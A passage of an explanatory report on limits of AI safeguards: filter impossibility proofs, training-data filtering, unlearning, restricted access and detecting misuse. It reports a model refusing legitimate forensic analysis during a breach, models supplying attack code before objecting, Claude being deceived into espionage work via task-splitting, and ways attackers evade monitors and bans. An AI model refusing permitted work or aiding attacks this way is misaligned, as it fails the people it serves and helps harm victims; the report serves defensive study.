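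If a policy is undecidable, a filter that blocks every forbidden answer must also block infinitely many permitted ones, and a filter that passes every permitted answer must also pass infinitely many forbidden ones. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, its designers could make it perfect by adding a list of exceptions, which the theorem rules out. Making the filter stricter can replace one kind of error with the other, but it can't eliminate both.

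Blocking by default can also cause harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy, and that people may need such answers to discover that the policy itself is wrong. Claude's refusals to public health researchers during the hantavirus outbreak show how this could happen.

### Ways around the trade-off

The trade-off assumes that the gatekeeper has to certify every safe program. Pérez-Acle notes that it may only need to certify the ones people are entitled to run. Let *P* be all the safe programs and *O* the programs that the company has promised to allow. The gatekeeper needs to admit some set *A* that contains everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*:

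*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

If the company promises to run only sales reports written from a fixed template, the gatekeeper can block everything that doesn't match the template. Operating systems already use gatekeepers of this type. One, called eBPF, admits extensions to the core of the system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

The share of safe programs that a simple rule rejects depends on the programs it has to judge. Pérez-Acle tested a rule like the cautious gatekeeper's on every possible machine of certain very small sizes. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

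A time limit removes the undecidability, because the gatekeeper can run a program until the limit and see what it does. But an attacker could write a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the gatekeeper finished with enough time left for the program to act, its verdict would be wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs, and a faster one will misjudge some programs or give no verdict on them.

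It can be easier to control what a program does than to predict it. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. In the example, the monitor would let all five programs start, then stop any that tried to delete the database. This works because deleting the database is a specific action that a computer can recognise. There is no such action for a monitor to stop when the harm is a person reading an explanation of how to make a weapon.

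The impossible cases are rare among programs not designed to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test run missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step run missed none among programs of any length. Attackers do not choose their programs at random, so these figures do not predict how well a short test would work against attackers.

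### Which guarantees the proofs exclude

Ball and colleagues show that a filter that uses little compute and cannot see inside the model cannot be guaranteed to work on every model somebody might build. Pérez-Acle and Amer and colleagues show that no filter can be guaranteed to block everything harmful and allow everything harmless when harm depends on what a program or set of instructions would eventually do, with no limit on how long that may take. Vassilev's proof does not add to these limits, because the statement it shows to be unprovable is not about filtering. A filter could still stop everything harmful by also refusing a great deal of harmless work.

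All these proofs assume that a policy gives one verdict on each prompt, answer or program. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that such a policy can be hard to write, because a maintainer and an attacker may send identical requests.

The proofs concern whether a perfect filter can exist, and none of them measures how hard it is to find the flaws in an imperfect one. A cipher, for example, can be secure in practice even though an attacker who tried every key would eventually break it.

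An infinite number of errors can also be a very small proportion of all cases. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven of the whole numbers from one to a million are powers of ten. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error rate. In Ball and colleagues' theorem, the disguised prompts are easy to write, but they work only because the researchers designed *M*′ to decode them. The theorem does not show how hard it is to attack a model built for ordinary use.

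Nobody has proved a lower limit on the effort a jailbreak takes, so the hours and dollars that testers report are still the best evidence available. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing rules that a system must "never" produce some kind of harm with a tolerated error rate for a stated type of use and attacker. Testers could check whether a filter met that standard, but they would have to check again whenever attackers found better methods.

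## Limiting capabilities: removing dangerous knowledge and restricting access

The proofs about filters all assume that the model behind the filter has dangerous capabilities. A company can also reduce those capabilities or restrict who can use the model, since nobody can jailbreak a model they cannot use. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI about its study of the same name, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses a question.

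Removing knowledge takes it away from everybody, including vaccine researchers, while restricting access requires the company to decide who may use it.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Training-data filtering removes dangerous documents from that collection before the model trains on them.

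O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology. They did not work with real weapons recipes. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that is close to what a bioweapon maker would need. Their full filter has four steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the test's subjects and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
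2. A simple program searches every document in the training collection for those terms. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents pass at this point.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and separates the dangerous subjects from ordinary biology.
4. The researchers remove what the classifier flags, add other text to make up the amount, and train a model from scratch.

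The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. For the main pretraining text, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the total. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. Someone can score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

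The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, more than ten times as long as the best other method.

Ten thousand steps is not much work in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost $136 at $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The WMDP tests and their accompanying data cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. This difficulty would stop a lone amateur more reliably than a government laboratory, which may already have the material.

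### How much a filter removes

Anthropic got a much smaller effect in an experiment published the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data had been filtered.

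The filter reduced the score on questions about such weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's lead over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the "33%" reduction the company reports. The model had little of this knowledge without the filter, and two-thirds of it remained with the filter. The researchers found no significant loss in other subjects, but a filter that removes so little would not be expected to do much damage elsewhere.

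The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a filter. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole collection. When the researchers used it as a second check on documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

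Filtering out whole documents may also be too coarse. When Alec Radford and colleagues trained the early model GPT-2 on English web pages, it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that removes whole documents must either leave such phrases in or discard a lot of useful English text.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to keep the models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology intact. During training, they either prevented each model from learning from the medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

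The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing would.

The results also eased a worry that models lacking dangerous knowledge might fail to recognise a dangerous question and so fail to refuse it. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic language had found the opposite. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the results differ because precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove them, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no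 particular facts and can develop from almost any text.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of this the leading companies do. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. But EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, a co-author of the study, told the magazine that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. A customer or regulator therefore has to test whether a model lacks the knowledge, and a model that has it but doesn't reveal it can look the same as one that never learned it.

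### Unlearning

Retraining a large model is very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to erase knowledge from a finished one, which is called unlearning. A typical method uses one set of text to forget and another to retain. It adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first and about as well as before on the second.

Unlearning can produce test scores that look excellent. In tests reported in *RA²* (2026), the original seven-billion-parameter model scored 63.7 per cent on WMDP-Bio. An older unlearning method lowered this to 27.3 per cent and the paper's new method to 29.3, both close to guessing. Putting a harmless question before the dangerous one made almost no difference. The new method aims to do less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. When a prompt mentioned pathogen safety and then asked what red blood cells do, the model still answered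 that they carry oxygen.

However, a low score does not show that the knowledge has gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that reduced the same model's score on cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent by altering its activations as it ran, without changing any weights. The knowledge was still in the model, and anyone who had the files could recover it by running the model without the method.

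Retraining is a better test. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a standard unlearning method is highly vulnerable when an attacker retrains the model on samples of the biology it had unlearned. The paper's proposed remedy held up better on one small model. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text, quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company that trained such a model on its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

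O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares the effect of later training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Hiding knowledge this way may still be useful in a hosted model, because users cannot change the weights. But like refusal training, it works only until somebody finds a prompt that gets around it.

### Knowledge that can be switched off

A newer method is meant to be as strong as filtering while keeping the knowledge available to people who need it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. GRAM adds groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model, with one module for each dangerous subject. The model learns as usual from ordinary text, but when it trains on virology, the general weights are frozen so that only the virology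 module changes.

The virology knowledge therefore collects in one module, which the company can delete after training. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, because each module can be kept or deleted. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the resulting models resisted retraining about as well as models trained on filtered data. The researchers tested models with up to five billion parameters, and the gap between models with and without a module grew with model size.

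Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help a person do.

### What a model can do without the knowledge

A user can supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

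The researchers reply that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. That is fair for a multiple-choice question with the answer in the abstract. It is less convincing for a strong model that can find twenty papers with a search tool, explain them to a beginner and identify where their findings conflict. Agents now do much of their own research, so the knowledge they retain from training matters less than it did.

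A capable model may also work out a dangerous fact from harmless ones. If the magicians' society removed every book that explains levitation from its chatbot's training data but kept the books on stage lighting, thin wire and carpentry, a clever enough chatbot would still work out how the trick is done. The society could remove the carpentry books too, but then the chatbot would be no use to anyone building a stage.

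Lead author Kyle O'Brien has since become more pessimistic. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and writes that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". This is compatible with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, because a filtered model keeps improving with size while falling further behind an unfiltered one. Neither study tested a model close to the size of today's leading models.

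Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove in cybersecurity than in biology. Details of how a particular virus spreads appear in a fairly small number of papers, and most users will never need them. Finding software flaws is a skill that a model learns from the same code, manuals and bug reports that teach it to program. Filtering out enough of this text to prevent attacks would probably ruin its ability to program. GRAM's tests included a cybersecurity module, but a model that is worse at predicting text about hacking may still be able to find a flaw in a login page.

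Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. A company could limit such abilities only by restricting who uses the model.

### One model for the public and one for partners

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of one model, are the best-known example of restricted access. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model at the time and than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

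This arrangement lets defenders use abilities that the public version blocks. Attackers could still reach those abilities through Fable 5, which has them too. A universal jailbreak of Fable's cyber safeguards would give any customer something close to Mythos without an application or a background check, so the restriction on Mythos is only as strong as those safeguards. If GRAM turned out to work for cybersecurity skills, deleting that module from the public version would remove this weakness.

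OpenAI chose to give access to far more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less when vetted users ask for help with defence. OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that completed verification checks. Axios describes this as a move from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

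| | Anthropic's Mythos 5, June 2026 | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | A small number of chosen partner organisations | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as planned |
| How they get in | Anthropic selects them | They apply and verify their identity |
| Main weakness | Leaves out most defenders | Gives attackers many more accounts to steal or fake |

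A short list of partners favours large organisations the company already knows. A volunteer who maintains a program used by thousands of hospitals may have a better claim to the model than a bank, but is less likely to be on the list. Moussouris made this complaint about Mythos in July. OpenAI's scheme could admit the volunteer if they are willing and able to prove their identity.

Access restrictions can also exclude people by nationality. When the US government began to relax its June order, it first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad. People in many countries use the same software, so delaying a foreign maintainer's access can leave American users exposed to flaws too.

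### When vetting fails

An identity check shows who someone is but gives little evidence of what they will do. It discourages people who fear prosecution and helps investigators after misuse has occurred. It is much less effective against a spy with a genuine job at a security company or a thief using an honest employee's stolen password.

The risk grows with the number of member organisations. If each has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others, a programme with 20 members has an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure in a year. With 200 members, the chance is 87 per cent. A company that wants to reach most defenders should therefore expect some attackers to get in, and should keep monitoring vetted accounts. It may have to watch them more closely than ordinary accounts, because fewer safeguards apply to them.

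O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could limit the loss by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. An attacker who took over a trusted session could search the database, but the developer could cut off access, and the public model would not contain the knowledge. Like filtering in general, this would work better for facts than for skills.

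Stealing the weights would be worse than stealing an account, and whether the thief copied Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would make no difference. If the public version lacked the dangerous modules, a thief would have to find the complete copy, which a company could keep on fewer machines under tighter guard.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model also stops helping once attackers can download an equally capable one. Open-weight models trail the leading hosted models by about two to seven months, depending on the estimate.

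Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each open-weight model lagged by finding when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Claude Fable 5.1's score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, because it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

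The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
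|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best model on 3 December | 3 months |

The October estimate came before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and 148 days later anyone could download a model with comparable skill on these tests. Moussouris had predicted in the summer that open-weight models would catch up within months, and on this evidence she was right.

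Simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones, and neither model completed the hardest range. But the comparison directly tests the restriction on Mythos 5 and suggests that the restriction kept this level of skill from the public for about five months.

Other evidence suggests that attackers would have little trouble using the open-weight models. In AISI's July tests, refusals barely slowed the testers. A long simulated attack cost about $85 in fees with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, however.

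All these estimates count from the date a proprietary model becomes available to customers. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true technical lead may be longer. That extra time would not help defenders outside the company who don't yet have access to the model.

### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the strongest models. These defenders can look for and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers can download a model that finds the same flaws.

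Five months can leave little time to install fixes, however. Suppose a company takes 30 days to vet a hospital's security team, and the team takes another 30 to find the worst flaws in the hospital's software. If the software's makers then need 60 days to write and test the fixes, the hospital has about 30 days left to install them. A hospital that never gets access has to rely on others to find the flaws in its software.

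Fixing a flaw can also help attackers in the short run. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model did not need the skill to find the flaws, because the fixes pointed to them. If restricted models let defenders publish more fixes, attackers with weaker models will have more to work from until updates reach users faster.

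Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that it is already too late to keep these abilities from malicious users. Uren was writing in June about a joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Later evidence supports Uren's view that the abilities would spread. But "moot" goes too far, because someone who downloads Kimi in November cannot exploit a flaw that defenders fixed in August on systems where users have installed the fix.

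Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the wave of serious flaws disclosed in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. His best guess is that repairs to the internet's software have sped up out of public view. He takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

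Delay helps much less in biology, where defences can take years to develop. A lag of a few months would give vaccine makers almost no head start, so removing the knowledge is more attractive. AISI also warns against applying its cyber estimates to other subjects, so the lag in dangerous biological skills could be quite different.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

The strictest way to restrict access to a model is not to release it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, described the debate over release in late November, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problems can be solved, and others want training to stop. Staff are also discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use.

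Outsiders cannot jailbreak a model that is kept internal, but dishonest employees could still misuse it and thieves could steal it. The model may also cause harm that nobody asked for, and Mills reports that both companies' strongest models have been hard to control in internal tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

If a company used a model only internally, outside defenders would lose their months of preparation while open-weight models continued to improve. The company could use the model to find and report flaws in other people's software, but it would have to choose whose to examine first. Governments and security teams also use public releases of hosted models to judge what open-weight models will be able to do a few months later. They would lose that warning unless the company told them what its internal models could do.

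## Detecting misuse after a safeguard fails

Some misuse of a released model will probably get past its safeguards, however carefully the company filters requests and vets users. Staff may still be able to spot the misuse in their records and ban the user. How well this works depends on what traces attackers leave and how easily they can return.

### The case for expecting breaches

In NIST's announcement of the theorem, Vassilev recommends that operators constantly red-team their systems, continuously update safeguards, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

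Anthropic expected people to find jailbreaks of Fable 5 and relied on monitoring to catch any its classifiers missed. When the model returned to the market, Anthropic said it was also setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new jailbreaks.

A company criticized for a jailbreak has an interest in arguing that jailbreaks are normal, but researchers with no model to defend had made similar arguments two years earlier. In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a company could prevent catastrophes even if its models were as easy to jailbreak as those of the time. They assumed that a would-be bioterrorist would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers from a model, which would give the company hundreds of chances to catch that person when it needed only one.

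Two months later the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a different reason in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, can look just like an ordinary work email. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email, so even a model that can't be jailbroken could be misused. They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

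*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some measures work best inside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept that training models to refuse is useful, and that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the user intends.

A company that relies on detection is making four assumptions:

- some misuse will get past its safeguards;
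- serious misuse leaves traces that the company can see;
- staff can tell those traces from legitimate work without too many false alarms;
- a banned attacker cannot cheaply return.

### What attackers' own records show

Strong evidence shows that misuse gets past safeguards. Some of it comes from attackers who accidentally left their conversations with AI models on the open internet. Cisco's security group Talos collected these logs and analysed them in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). The group found that safeguards had given little protection on any of the platforms, even though the attackers used no sophisticated techniques.

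One person with little programming skill, who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, asked a model for software to knock websites offline. The model objected repeatedly, but only after supplying a basic working version. Another attacker switched to a model without safeguards after meeting refusals while looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram. That attacker's AI agent later copied a database of over 1,300 users. In a third case, a toolkit called Hephaestus broke into several organisations over a period of months, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found almost no sign that any model had resisted.

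The logs are a useful check on AI companies' own reports, which cover only the misuse that the companies noticed. But the logs are also biased, because they come from people careless enough to expose them. They don't show how many other attackers gave up after a refusal, or how many of these users were later banned.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes dozens of breaches that the company dealt with between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one involved its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt at illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Fable's stronger safeguards may explain the difference. Attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or misused Fable undetected.

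### The traces that misuse leaves

The best-documented case of detection is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

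The group had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could work. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

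Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, so detection came too late for some victims. The company's report gives no start date for the campaign, so readers cannot calculate how long the attackers went unnoticed. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers, since it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

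Heavy automated use is easy to see in a company's records, but a person who needs only a few answers leaves much less evidence. Greenblatt and Shlegeris give an example in which a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of catching each harmful request. If detections are independent, the chance that it misses all of *n* requests is 0.95^*n*. The chance of catching someone is therefore 99.4 per cent over 100 requests, about 79 per cent over 30, and about 40 per cent over ten. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that a few very good answers might be enough to make a model dangerous, though they doubt it.

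It is generous to assume that a monitor has an independent chance of catching each misuse attempt, because a disguise that fools it once may fool it every time. One proposed remedy is to combine several monitors that differ in how they were trained and in which parts of a conversation they see. To test the whole system, biologists and AI experts would try to get about 50 varied harmful requests past it. This would measure the share of attempts the monitors catch, which companies' accounts of individual cases cannot do.

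Even a 99.4 per cent chance of catching each attacker may not be enough if there are many attackers. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one finishes is about 70 per cent. To address this, Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest requiring a company to either close its biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to make bioweapons with the company's models.

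Some of the best evidence of misuse appears outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. A tip from two groups that investigate Russian influence led Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic.

| Operation | How the company found it | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025 | Sustained activity triggered detection | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
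| Guided-rocket developers in Yemen, reported by Anthropic in 2026 | Internal investigation | The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, reported by Anthropic in 2026 | Tip from outside investigators | A local radio station was broadcasting its material daily |
| Scam network in Cambodia, reported by OpenAI in 2026 | Lead from WhatsApp | The network was running investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes |

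Influence operations may be easier to catch early, because the operators often plan and write their material with the model before anyone else sees it. Anthropic found a French advertising agency using Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites, and removed its account before the sites had attracted a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two banned groups, one of which had asked ChatGPT to edit internal work reports describing its goals and its plans to avoid detection on social media. Most of the posts OpenAI traced to the two groups had drawn little or no response.

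These cases show that companies can detect serious misuse, but not how often they do. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using automated safeguards and its own investigators. Nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers had published no reliable evidence of how well their monitoring worked. The companies have since published many more cases, but they still haven't reported what share of misuse they detect.

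### Telling misuse from legitimate work

Because serious misuse is rare, even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company handles ten million conversations a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector that catches 99 per cent of malicious conversations will find nearly all ten. But if it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it will flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, and only about one flag in a thousand will be right. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the company will need more than 100 reviewers working eight hours a day.

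A second automated check could cut the 10,000 false alarms to about ten and keep nearly all the true ones, if it had the same error rates as the first detector and made its mistakes independently. About half of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the two detectors will share some mistakes, so the second check will do worse than this.

Reviewers have more evidence when they look at whole accounts instead of single conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an analyst can take time to review them. An analyst can also look for an actual attack as evidence of the user's intent. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators searched public sources and found online activity that matched tactics a user had described to ChatGPT.

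To calculate the benefit in a simple case, suppose that every user sends 100 requests and one user in a million is an attacker. The monitor flags each request independently, with a 5 per cent chance of flagging an attacker's request and a 0.1 per cent chance of flagging anyone else's. The company can investigate every account with at least one flag, or wait until an account has three.

| Rule for investigating an account | Attackers caught | Innocent users investigated | Investigated accounts that belong to attackers |
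|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 99.4% | 9.5% | About 1 in 96,000 |
| At least three flags | 88% | 0.015% | About 1 in 170 |

Waiting for three flags before reviewing an account lets a few more attackers finish, but it keeps the reviewers' work manageable. The calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms are spread evenly among innocent users. A virologist or a professional security tester may routinely send requests that look suspicious and collect three flags within hours.

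Even a complete record sometimes does not show whether a user's work was legitimate. Cisco Talos read 64 AI sessions from a Portuguese-speaking security tester in Brazil. Some evidence suggested legitimate consultancy, such as test spreadsheets and a report attributed to a security company. But the tester also tried to guess passwords on a server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. Elsewhere in the logs, a researcher with over 40 catalogued findings appeared to be doing honest work for a company that pays for reports of flaws. Both used a model to look for ways into other people's systems, and the main difference was whether the owners had agreed.

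In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, Goertzel suggests that a company verify a user's identity and control of the code before releasing anything that could help an attacker exploit it. This would help the owner of a small website, who can easily prove control of it, but would be less useful for a volunteer examining a widely used program that belongs to somebody else.

False alarms do less harm when they lead to a review than when they block an answer. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a break-in in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the attack. If the model had answered and flagged the conversation, Hugging Face could have continued investigating while a reviewer checked the flag. But reviewing an answer afterwards is a poor substitute for blocking it when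 a single answer could do grave harm.

### Whether a banned attacker can return

Banning an account only helps if the attacker cannot easily open another. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds and *d* the chance that the company detects it and bans the account. If these are independent, an attempt neither succeeds nor leads to a ban with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*). The chance that the account succeeds at some point, either before the ban or on the attempt that causes it, is:

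*s* / [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]

With *s* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.02, this comes to 0.001/0.02098, or about 4.8 per cent. The account lasts about 50 attempts on average, whereas without a ban the attacker could make thousands. But an attacker who goes through 20 accounts has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one.

A strict identity check that held each person to one account would bring an attacker's chance of success back down to 4.8 per cent. Even a check that criminals can get around raises their costs. At that rate, an attacker needs about 21 accounts, on average, to succeed once. Those accounts would cost about $105 at $5 each, or about $42,000 if each one required a $2,000 false identity.

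A company can also learn from each ban. If recognising a returning attacker's habits raises the detection rate from 2 per cent to 10 per cent per attempt, the attacker's chance of success over 20 accounts falls from 62 per cent to about 18 per cent. The attacker may be learning too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. An earlier ban had not kept the operators away, but OpenAI was able to recognise them when they returned.

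The 99.4 per cent figure in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example also depends on keeping banned users out. At a 5 per cent chance of detection per request, an account lasts about 20 requests on average. Someone who needed 100 answers could collect them with about six accounts, because the answers from each account remain useful after it is banned. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would therefore require a passport or similar proof of identity for access to a model with advanced biology. They would report to the FBI anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism, and might temporarily ban that person's close associates too.

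They expect such checks to be harder to impose in cybersecurity, because companies cannot easily separate hacking skills from the model that everyone uses. They also think more failures would be tolerable there. AI models add to the damage from cybercrime mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper, so limiting that damage to under $100 million might only require keeping harmful requests under about 100,000. The estimate is from early 2024, when models mostly gave advice. An agent that can carry out much of a break-in may do far more damage per request.

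Recent cases show several ways attackers keep their access. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but both groups in its June report reached the service through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who defeated automated identity checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and stockpiled the verified accounts. An AI company that introduced similar checks could expect similar attacks.

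Other attackers steal API keys, the codes customers' programs use to connect to a hosted model, instead of opening accounts. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

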